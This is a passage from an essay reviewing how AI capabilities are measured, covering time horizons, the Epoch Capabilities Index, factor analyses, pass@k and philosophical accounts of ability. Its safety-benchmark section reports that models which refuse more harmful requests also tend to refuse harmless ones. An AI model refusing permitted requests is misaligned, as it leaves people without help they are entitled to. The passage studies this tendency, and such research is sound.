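This has the same form as the law of radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A system with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's work, which explains how it can manage a one-day task but not a two-day one.

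For a system with a two-hour horizon, Ord's equation and METR's give these chances of success:

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's equation, slope 0.6 | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |
| Constant risk | 92% | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

Ord drew his curves over METR's for six systems and judged, without a formal comparison, that the two sets fitted about equally well overall, although his curves have one parameter per system and METR's have two. If his account is right, it suggests that these systems failed at long tasks because such tasks have many steps and the systems rarely recovered from a mistake in any of them.

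People seem to behave differently. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at six hours and under 1% at twelve (Ord's text gives 12.5% and 6.25%, which doesn't follow from his equation). The actual rate at twelve hours was above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the average may mix strong people, who keep succeeding on long tasks, with weaker ones, who don't. The people who set the scale had a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, so a system that fails half of its two-hour tasks is not necessarily doing worse than they did.

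A constant risk per minute does not easily explain Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch. A system with a half-life of ten minutes should complete 87% of two-minute tasks but only 12.5% of half-hour tasks. For the two success rates to be nearly equal, the risk per minute would have to be almost fifteen times lower in the half-hour tasks. Ord accepts that risks may differ between tasks, but if they do, human time alone does not determine the chance of success. A constant risk also does not explain the sudden collapses in accuracy that Hou and colleagues found. Ord's equation is a useful first approximation for METR's tasks, and where it fails, something other than the number of steps matters.

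### Human time inferred from machine results

Timing people is slow and expensive. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to avoid it by estimating human time from AI systems' results. They fitted a two-parameter model to results on METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, without using human times. They then compared the estimated difficulty of METR's tasks with the known human times. A straight line explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time.

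This line lets them convert the difficulty of any other item into an estimated human time. They tested it on Cybench, a set of challenges from computer-security competitions, using only challenges that at least one system had solved. About 92% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded human time. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, asked to estimate the times from the task descriptions, consistently overestimated them.

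The close fit on METR's tasks is consistent with the flat stretch. Those tasks range from one second to 30 hours, almost 17 doublings, and the flat stretch covers only about four, so a straight line can fit well overall and still be wrong there.

BRIDGE finds that the horizons of the best systems doubled about every six months. Liu and colleagues describe this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent, because the data include METR's results and the conversion into hours uses METR's human times.

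The method also can't identify tasks that are hard for machines but easy for people. If every system fails a five-minute task because of some quirk, BRIDGE will assign it a long human time, and nobody will notice the mistake unless they time a person doing it. For new benchmarks, "human time" is therefore little more than machine difficulty expressed in hours.

### Machine effort on Project Euler

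Difficulty for machines can also be measured by the amount of work they do. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, compared the two kinds of effort on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require some programming. For human time they took the geometric mean of the five fastest recorded solutions. For machine effort they divided all the tokens a system generated on a problem, the small pieces of text that language models produce, by its number of correct answers. They then fitted

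machine effort = c × (human time)<sup>k</sup>

The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that machines' search time grows much faster with difficulty than people's, which would make k greater than 1. Holmes and Schmitt found a k below 1 for 20 of 25 combinations of language model and settings. For GPT-5.4, k was 0.64, so when people needed ten times as long, the model needed about 4.4 times as many tokens.

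This result covers only problems that a system solved at least half the time, so it excludes those where its search mostly failed. Holmes and Schmitt also suggest that people spend much of their time writing the program, which language models do quickly. Unnecessary checking on easy problems could lower k too. Effort and success are therefore different measures of difficulty, since a system may need relatively little extra work on the harder problems it can solve and still fail the hardest ones.

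Success fell as human time increased. Ord's constant-risk equation explained a median of 92% of the variation between groups of problems. However, this analysis excluded groups in which a system solved nothing, which could hide a sudden collapse in success. Holmes and Schmitt do not consider the result strong support for Ord's explanation, because a Project Euler problem often depends on one good idea rather than a long chain of steps.

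Calculated with METR's equation, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 3.4 hours on Project Euler, compared with about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. The system may be weaker at Project Euler problems, but the human times also come from different kinds of people. Project Euler's come from the fastest solvers on a site for enthusiasts, while METR's come from contractors new to the code. Horizons from two benchmarks are comparable only if similar people set the times for both.

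### What hours add, and what they assume

Expressing ability in hours of human time gives the estimate a meaning outside the test. An ability of 1.8 shows only where a system stands among the others tested, while a horizon of 12 hours also gives some idea of the work it could do. The human times don't change when stronger systems appear, so one scale can cover systems from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra. A system with a four-hour horizon can complete tasks twice as long as a system with a two-hour horizon can at the same success rate, but this doesn't mean it has twice the ability.

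The scale also assumes that human time predicts which tasks machines will fail. Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicts this well on METR's software tasks as a whole, but they cite two studies in which it did not, one by METR on understanding videos and another on a broad range of jobs. A tester can still calculate a horizon from such data, but it will be a poor predictor of which tasks the system can do. Ord mentions simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly and AI systems can't, and routine calculations for which the reverse is true.

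Kwa and colleagues found that, even among software tasks of the same length, AI systems did worse on "messier" ones, such as those with scarce resources or a changing environment. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

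METR expects one system's horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A system might have a horizon of a week for programming and a few minutes for some other kind of work. A single figure, such as an average, would hide the difference that matters most to someone deciding what to use the system for.

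## One trait, several traits or a set of separate skills

We need at least two numbers to describe a system whose time horizon is far longer for programming than for other work. Whether most systems are like this is partly an empirical question. If systems that do well on one kind of test nearly always do well on the others, a single number loses little information; otherwise we need several. If success depends on whether a system has every skill on some list, an ability scale may be the wrong tool.

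### One general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked unrelated. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called g for general intelligence, lay behind all the scores. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of his work, looks for a few unobserved quantities, or factors, that would account for the correlations among many tests. If there is only one factor f, the score on test j is

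x<sub>j</sub> = λ<sub>j</sub>f + e<sub>j</sub>

Here x<sub>j</sub> and f are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading λ<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and e<sub>j</sub> covers everything specific to the test, including error. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. For example, three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. An analyst starts with the correlations and works backwards to the loadings. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that comes from the factor, which is 81%, 64% and 49% for these three tests. If the correlation between two tests is higher than the product of their loadings, perhaps because both involve writing code, the analyst adds another factor.

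*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes the first two applications to language models, which gave different results. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 34 tasks from HELM and found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The fit was poor by the usual standards, as they expected with so few models. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac used 591 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They could not get an acceptable fit with a set of separate abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, so they settled on two factors. The first was a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and the second covered reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

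These results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two factors, and correlated factors can have a more general factor above them. Many psychologists picture human intelligence this way, with g at the top and broad abilities below it.

The size of a general factor also depends on which systems are in the sample. Suppose each of two benchmark scores is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated specific skill, and each specific skill has a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 9 among the systems sampled, the two scores correlate at 0.9. If it has a variance of 1, they correlate at 0.5, even though the tests and the way each system produces its answers are the same. A sample that runs from early language models to the latest ones will therefore show a stronger general factor than a sample of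 close competitors.

This makes changes over time hard to interpret. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis. Its first component is the weighted sum of scores with the most variance. For 19 language models with results on all five of the main benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then grouped models by release date, using four of the benchmarks. The first component explained 92% for the eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for the four released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length began to appear.

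Krakauer suggests that general ability was splitting into more specialised abilities, but presents this as provisional because the samples are so small. If only four models were tested on four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would typically account for about 60% of the variance. The newest models also scored near the top of some of these benchmarks, which leaves little variation from which to measure correlations.

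### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single scale for AI systems is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index, from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks. It uses the two-parameter item response model but treats a whole benchmark as one item:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the language model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

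Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A benchmark whose questions range from very easy to very hard also has a shallow slope, because scores rise gradually as models improve, so a shallow slope does not necessarily mean that the questions are poor.

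The index can compare models from different years that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link their benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses this common scale to forecast capabilities, estimate the rate of algorithmic improvement and look for sudden accelerations. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A score near 0% or 100% shows only that a model is well below or above the benchmark's difficulty.

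All of this assumes that one number describes a model well enough. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* checks the assumption with a principal component analysis. Every benchmark contributed positively to the first component, which explained about half the variance. This share is much lower than Krakauer's 90%, probably because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied. Even half may be too high, because Epoch filled in missing scores with estimates based on similar models, which tends to make the scores look more orderly than they are.

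The second component was on the borderline between a real pattern and noise. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

Epoch also publishes separate values for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software, Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one domain. A model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well at mathematics as a model with a general value of 160 would be expected to. If a single trait accounted for performance in every domain, such gaps would be no larger than the estimation error. The values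 can't show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch's scaling makes every domain rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

### Does a mathematics benchmark measure mathematics?

Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, a construct being the abstract property a test is meant to measure. Kearns describes two kinds of evidence for it. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

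AI benchmarks in the same category correlate strongly, but only slightly more strongly than benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. A mathematics benchmark is therefore informative about a model, but a good deal of that information is not specific to mathematics.

Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflected a language model's size, meaning its number of adjustable parameters. He tested this on 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when he removed the effect of size. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. He then fitted a new statistical model that included size and related scores to abilities by a logistic curve instead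 of a straight line. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory, but one of his comparisons undermines this. When he used the logistic curve without including size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with size included. This suggests that the change of curve, rather than the addition of size, broke up the dominant factor. The new factors also correlate with size, one of them more closely than the old general factor did.

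The general factor would still be real even if size explained it, just as a runner's fitness is real even though training produced it. Better predictions on new tasks would be a stronger argument for the new factors. Kearns left out each task in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it. His average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

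### Several traits in safety benchmarks

Results on safety benchmarks are clearer evidence for more than one dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the abilities of 134 language models separately on each of eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The number of factors here comes from the pattern of results, unlike the scales behind ADeLe's ability profiles, which researchers chose in advance.

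| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Models score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Ability on HarmBench has a correlation of 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, but ability on OR-Bench-Hard correlates negatively with both (between −0.67 and −0.77). Models that refuse more harmful requests thus tend to refuse more harmless ones. If all three benchmarks measured an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, all the correlations would be positive. The benchmarks seem instead to measure a tendency to refuse, which can be too strong or too weak.

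An average of such scores can be misleading. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard penalises unnecessary refusals. A model that refuses everything would average 83% on those six, more than a model that made the right choice 80% of the time on both kinds of request.

The evidence is strong for a second dimension but weaker for a third. As a check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted item response models with one to four abilities directly to the individual answers, and measured how well each predicted the answers of AI models left out of the fitting. Adding a second ability improved the predictions more than twice as much as adding a third, and a fourth added little. The two-ability model scored best on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. The researchers regard two dimensions as well established and use the third to describe additional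 structure.

The third factor may come from the scoring. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC score responses by matching text. The other six use a trained language model or classifier. A model that phrases its refusals unusually could do badly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC for that reason alone. The label "truthfulness" is also doubtful, because Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their labels summarise patterns in the data and are not validated constructs.

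### Skills that a system has or lacks

Factor models represent traits as quantities, while cognitive diagnosis models, also from educational testing, represent them as a list of skills, each of which the test-taker either has or lacks. A table called a Q-matrix records which skills each item requires. Jo and Wilson give the example of 3 + 4 − 1, which requires addition and subtraction.

The commonest version has an AND rule, under which a test-taker needs every required skill. If system i has them all, its chance of success on item j is 1 − s<sub>j</sub>, where s<sub>j</sub> is the slip parameter. If it lacks any of them, its chance is g<sub>j</sub>, the guessing parameter. An alternative OR rule applies when any one of the skills is enough, for instance because there are several ways to solve the problem. With a slip parameter of 0.1 and a guessing parameter of 0.2, the chances of success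 are:

| Skills the system has | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 90% | 90% |
| Addition only | 20% | 90% |
| Subtraction only | 20% | 90% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% |

Suppose the four rows are equally likely at first, and a system fails 3 + 4 − 1 under the AND rule. The chance that it has both skills falls from 25% to 4%, and the other three possibilities rise to 32% each. The system probably lacks at least one skill, but the failure doesn't show which. If the system then solves 3 + 4, an item that needs only addition and has the same slip and guessing parameters, the chance of "addition only" rises to 64%. The chance that the system can add is now 72%, and the chance that it can subtract is 22%.

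This is more useful than a score of one out of two, because it suggests which skill to work on. But someone has to know which skills each item needs. Ten skills allow 1,024 combinations, and a badly designed test can't distinguish some of them. If every item that needs subtraction also needs addition, a system with only subtraction has the same chance of success on every item as a system with neither skill. The all-or-nothing assumption also fits AI systems poorly, because their accuracy at addition changes with the length of the numbers. Evaluators could divide addition into smaller skills, such as carrying, but a model might carry correctly in one place and incorrectly in another.

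### Five theories and one set of results

Jo and Wilson present cognitive diagnosis as one of five theories of what a capability is.

| Theory | What the test is meant to reveal |
|---|---|
| Classical test theory | A true score on a kind of test |
| Item response theory | One or more abilities, each a matter of degree |
| Cognitive diagnosis | Which skills the test-taker has |
| Bayesian network | Skills that depend on one another, such as a skill and its prerequisites |
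| Response time | Speed as well as accuracy |

Response times are less informative for AI systems than for people, because they depend on hardware and network traffic. Jo and Wilson suggest that researchers might instead measure how much computing a system uses on a problem.

The theories were all developed for people, and they share the assumption that errors are random once ability is taken into account. Because the errors of AI systems depend on wording, Jo and Wilson add a term for it:

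result = success predicted by the theory + effect of the wording + random error

Suppose a question has three equally natural wordings, and a system succeeds 90% of the time on the first and 60% on each of the others. Its average is 70%, so the wording effects are +20, −10 and −10 points. A benchmark that uses only the first wording will measure 90%. Adding other questions will reduce this error only if their wording effects are unrelated, so that they tend to cancel out. But the same few people usually write all the questions in a benchmark, in much the same style. If that style suits one system, it may raise the system's score on hundreds of questions.

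To separate ability from wording, Jo and Wilson assume that the wording effects for each question average to zero across all its natural wordings. This assumption is more a decision about what "ability" means than a discovery about AI, because if the effects averaged +5 points, one could add those 5 points to the system's ability and the effects would then average zero. The difficult part is deciding which wordings are natural and how common each one is. A computer scientist and a child may ask for the same sum in different ways, so a system could have a different ability for each of them.

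Evaluators can approximate the average by rewording each question many times. Jo and Wilson did this for seven small language models on eight tasks, using 20 variations of each question. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average by up to 15 percentage points, and on the same task it could be too high for one model and too low for another. On questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one with the original wording but lower when scores were averaged over the variations. In a smaller test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were generally smaller but did not disappear. The variations also have their own style, so they reduce the bias only if they are closer than the original is to the wordings people actually use.

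After accounting for wording, Jo and Wilson applied four of the theories to the same results, leaving out response time. Average accuracy and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order, though item response theory separated some of them more clearly with fewer questions. The two skill-based theories also mostly agreed, except on social reasoning, where the Bayesian network gave markedly higher estimates.

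The reason was a task in which models had to pick a film similar to several others. In the cognitive diagnosis model, only poor social reasoning could account for bad results on this task. The network also included knowledge of the world as a skill, and this accounted for much of the failure in its estimates. Jo and Wilson chose both sets of skills as a demonstration, so neither estimate can be called correct. They also allowed the skills in the cognitive diagnosis model to vary by degree, so the comparison did not test the idea that a system simply has a skill or lacks it. In this experiment, the theories led to similar judgments of which models were better but to considerably more varied explanations of the differences.

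### Is the trait real?

The psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that a good fit does not show that systems contain something corresponding to θ. The usual statistical models describe differences between test-takers, and abilities may be organised differently within any one of them. Among typists, for example, the fastest may also make the fewest mistakes, because they have had the most practice. But any one of them will make more mistakes by typing faster, so it would be wrong to infer from the comparison between typists that a typist could reduce mistakes by speeding up.

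AI systems could produce the same illusion. Suppose several developers each train a system on ten unrelated skills, with separate data for each skill, and richer developers buy more data for all ten. Scores on the ten skills will be highly correlated across systems, and a single factor will fit the scores very well. Yet the skills may have nothing in common within any system. If two of them were chess and law, training a system without the chess data would not change what it knows about law.

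Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation of its general dimension. On the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves performance on all of them. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same under either explanation. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and similar tasks and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Krakauer describes an older version of the dispute, between those who treat g as a cause of test results and those who treat it as a statistical regularity. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a rival explanation, that tests correlate because each draws on a sample of many small processes and the samples overlap.

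A realist can accept the point about typists and still hold that abilities exist. Two engines can have the same power although one burns petrol and the other runs on a battery, and a difference in power explains why one car climbs a hill faster than another. Ability could likewise explain differences between systems without having the same internal basis in each. Borsboom and his colleagues were realists in roughly this sense. They argued that the usual way of using these models makes little sense unless abilities exist, since an estimate of an ability can be wrong only if there is something for it to be wrong about. Realists can also point out that different sets of tests give almost the same g in people, with correlations above 0.95 in a study that Krakauer cites.

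An instrumentalist replies that none of this is necessary, because θ is just a convenient summary of past results and should be judged only by how well it predicts new ones. The Epoch index can rank language models well without corresponding to anything inside them. This is enough for many purposes, but the causes still matter for prediction. If the contingent explanation is right, the index will predict well only while developers continue to improve everything at once. A developer that spent its whole budget on programming could produce a system with an excellent programming score and a poor score on law, which no one could have predicted from the earlier data.

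I think the evidence so far supports only a modest realism, on which AI systems differ in real and fairly general ways but have no known single ability inside them.

 

Researchers can test this more directly in AI than in people. They can copy a system, train one copy only on mathematics and see whether its programming or its knowledge of law also improves. They can also test a single system repeatedly during training or, as Kearns suggests, interfere with the parts of the network that seem to support an ability and see which results change. Across 134 language models, refusing harmful requests correlates negatively with answering harmless ones, but only retraining one of those models and testing it again would show whether it could get better at both.

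## What a partial success rate shows

Repeated tests of one system can also help with the more basic question of what its success rate means. A system that succeeds at some kind of task 60% of the time may do all such tasks unreliably, do some perfectly and others never, or be able to do only a few and guess on the rest. The success rate alone therefore doesn't establish that the system has the ability to some degree.

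### Two facts behind one rate

Suppose systems F and G both have a 50% success rate on a benchmark. F has a 50% chance of solving each item, while G always solves half of the items and never solves the rest. If testers run each item once, F and G get about the same score, however many items there are. If testers run each item five times, F solves most items on some runs but not others, while G's result on each item never changes.

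| Over five runs | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|
| Items solved at least once | 97% | 50% |
| Items solved every time | 3% | 50% |

F fails an item five times in a row with probability (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 32, so over five runs it solves 31 of every 32 items at least once. By the same calculation, it solves only 1 in 32 items all five times. Extra runs do not change G's results.

It is fair to say that F has the ability to some degree. If the items that G solves have something in common, such as being sums of up to seven digits, it would be better to say that G completely has a narrower ability.

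In AI papers, pass@k usually means the share of items that a system solves at least once in k runs, and pass<sup>k</sup> means the share that it solves in all k runs. Pass@k matters to people who can check the answers and keep a good one, such as programmers with a set of tests, while pass<sup>k</sup> matters to people who have to rely on every answer.

Most systems fall somewhere between F and G, with a chance of success that varies from item to item. The correlation between two runs on the same item measures how much it varies:

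ρ = variance of the items' success chances / (μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the average success rate. F has a ρ of 0, because all its items have the same chance, and G has a ρ of 1. For values in between, we also need to know how the chances are distributed. If they follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, an average of 50% gives these results over five runs:

| ρ | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
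|---|---|---|
| 0 (system F) | 97% | 3% |
| 1/3 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 (system G) | 50% | 50% |

When ρ is 1/3, all chances from 0 to 1 are equally common.

### Results from repeated runs

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives unusually detailed counts. Three language models answered 100 questions 20 times each, and the table shows how many questions each model had at each success rate.

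| Correct runs out of 20 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 60 | 56 |
| 1–4 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| 5–9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10–14 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 15–19 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| All 20 | 27 | 5 | 1 |

GPT-5.5's average must lie between 48% and 57%, close to the averages of F and G in the example. If it had the same chance of success on every question, about 95 of the 100 questions would fall in the two middle rows, from 5 to 14 correct runs, but only 16 did. It was always right or always wrong on 52 questions, and the correlation between its runs was roughly 0.7. This pattern is closer to G than to F, although its results on the other 48 questions varied between runs.

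On other tasks the results were less consistent. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex attempted 581 problems that called for a formal specification of a program. Its success rates in three runs were similar, at 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6%, but it solved 75.6% of the problems at least once and only 34.8% all three times. A system like F would have solved 92% at least once and 18% all three times, and a system like G 57% on both measures. The correlation between runs was about 0.45. A steady average therefore does not show that a system keeps solving the same problems.

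Counting tasks completed at least once can rank systems in the opposite order from counting tasks completed every time. In one of two settings in *Bank-World* (2026), language models made eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. Grok completed 22 tasks at least once but none every time. Sol completed 14 at least once, including five that it completed every time. Grok therefore looks better only to someone who can recognise a good result among eight attempts.

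A single run can also fail to show that one strong system is more consistent than another. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compared GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6-Sol on 25 solvable engineering problems, and the margins of error around their first-run scores overlapped. Over three runs, Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 every time.

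Some of the consistency in such results arises because any system will keep failing items that are far too hard for it and keep solving very easy ones. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this in the fuller of their two models of METR's results. The model first uses a system's ability and a task's difficulty to calculate an expected chance of success, say 50%. It then draws a separate chance for that system on that task from a beta distribution with an average of 50%, and applies it to all the system's runs on the task. Their ρ therefore measures the correlation between runs that remains once ability and difficulty are fixed. This correlation might arise, for example, because a system happens to know the software library that one task requires.

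METR's standard analysis treats runs as independent and bases the chance of success only on the system and the task's human time. If that were right, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Not all of the gap is due to ρ, because some tasks are harder or easier for machines than their human time suggests, and the fuller model accounts for these differences separately.

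Correlated runs, like related systems, add less information than the same number of independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, eight runs on one task provide about as much information about a system's success rate on tasks of that difficulty as 1.8 runs on separate tasks. Testers should therefore add tasks to estimate a success rate precisely, but they have to repeat tasks to find out whether a system is more like F or more like G.

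### Missed putts and lucky darts

Even a complete record of repeated runs shows only how often a system succeeded, and philosophers have long pointed out that success and ability don't always go together. According to a traditional view, the conditional analysis, having the ability to do something means that you would do it if you tried. The British philosopher J. L. Austin challenged this view in 1956 with the example of a good golfer who tries to sink an easy putt and misses. She tried and didn't sink it, so it is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, but we still think she can sink putts like that.

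The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) offers a possible reply based on the difference between general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player without a racquet has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve here and now. The golfer may likewise have lacked the specific ability to sink that putt while keeping the general one. Claims about what an AI system can do are nearly always about general abilities, so a single failure does not refute them. The slip parameter in an item response model similarly allows for a system failing an item despite having the ability it tests.

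Anthony Kenny, another British philosopher, described the opposite case in 1975. A hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in his life and could not do it again. He succeeded without having the ability in the sense that matters. In a weaker sense, people are able to do whatever they do, so someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. The stronger sense requires some control over the result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that control may come in degrees.

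A multiple-choice test produces lucky darts in large numbers. Suppose a system answers 60% of four-option questions correctly. If it either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random, and k is the share it knows, then

0.60 = k + (1 − k)/4

which gives a k of 47%. The system guesses on the other 53% and gets a quarter of those right, which supplies the remaining 13 points. More than a fifth of its correct answers are therefore luck. The three-parameter item response model makes the same correction. With a discrimination of 1 and no guessing floor, a success rate of 60% would put the system's ability 0.41 above the difficulty of the questions. With a floor of 0.25, it is 0.13 below.

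Repeated runs can make lucky guesses look like ability. If this system guesses afresh each time, it will get 87% of the questions right at least once in five runs (pass@5), although it knows the answers to only 47%. The share it gets right every time will be very close to 47%. With enough runs, pass@k on a multiple-choice test approaches 100% even for a system that knows none of the answers.

The correction depends on how the system guesses. If it can always rule out two of the four options, its guesses succeed half the time, and a score of 60% means it knows only 20% of the answers outright. Ruling out two options also takes some knowledge, which is not counted here. If the system always guesses the same wrong answer, repeated runs will make its guesses look like settled errors. The correction also applies only to the total, so it cannot identify which correct answers were guesses.

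In another of Kenny's examples, someone with a face-down pack can pick a card that is either red or black, but cannot pick a red one on request. Similarly, a system that lists all four options is certain to include the correct answer, but this doesn't show that it can choose the right one. A high pass@k is evidence that a system can produce a set of answers that includes a good one. Whether that amounts to an ability to solve the problem depends on whether the system, or something else in its scaffold, can pick out the good one.

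### Abilities that come in degrees

If one success and one failure both prove little, ability presumably has something to do with how often a person succeeds. The German philosopher Romy Jaster develops this idea in *Agents' Abilities* (2020). She holds that people are able to do something if they do it in a large enough share of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. The golfer passes this test, but the darts player doesn't. The required share depends on the context, just as the height that counts as tall differs between toddlers and basketball players.

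On this view most abilities come in degrees, and in two different ways. An archer who hits the target more often is more reliable. A pianist who plays a piece more beautifully achieves more, even if both pianists get through it every time. Jaster combines the two in a simple formula:

success rate = m × R + n × A

R is reliability, the share of situations in which the person does the thing at all. A is achievement, the average quality of the performances on a scale from 0 to 1, counting failures as 0. The weights m and n depend on what matters in the context. Suppose one pianist plays a piece at a quality of 0.6 every time, and another plays it flawlessly 60% of the time and otherwise breaks down. Both have an A of 0.6, but the first has an R of 1 and the second an R of 0.6. With equal weights of one half, the first pianist scores 0.8 and the second 0.6.

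The formula arguably counts reliability twice, because every breakdown also lowers the average quality. But Jaster offers it only as an illustration, and achievement could be measured in other ways. For an emergency doctor, for example, the worst performance may matter more than the average.

An AI system's partial success rate can come from partly correct results on most tasks or from a mix of successes and complete failures. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks systems to rebuild existing programs from scratch and runs tests on each result. Across roughly 1,800 runs, the median program passed 32% of its tests. Most of these programs did something right but few did everything right, so this result differs from solving 32% of the tasks. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found both patterns on 58 word puzzles. The commercial models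 scored consistently high and never failed a puzzle completely, while the openly available Qwen models had a mixture of moderate scores and complete failures, in which they produced no valid words. A user who knew only the average score could not tell whether to expect many incomplete answers or an occasional useless one.

Jaster's account also explains why the choice of items and settings matters. A success rate on a benchmark estimates ability only if the benchmark is a fair sample of the relevant situations. Some testers switch off the randomness with which a language model chooses its words. The model then gives nearly the same answer in every run, so any system will look like G. These runs show only that the answer is stable when nothing changes, not whether the system would still solve the item with a slightly different question or prompt. We usually care about those situations too.

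On this account, F and G have the same degree of ability on the whole benchmark, since both succeed in half of the situations. They differ only on a smaller class of tasks, where G's rate may be 100% or zero. The question "To what degree can it do this?" therefore has no clear answer until we say which tasks "this" includes.

### Harding and Sharadin's analysis

Jaster's account depends on intentions, and it is unclear whether AI systems have any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "ability" for agents, so a glass has a disposition to break but no abilities. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, try to avoid this dispute by reviving the conditional analysis for language models and replacing "trying" with something testers can check.

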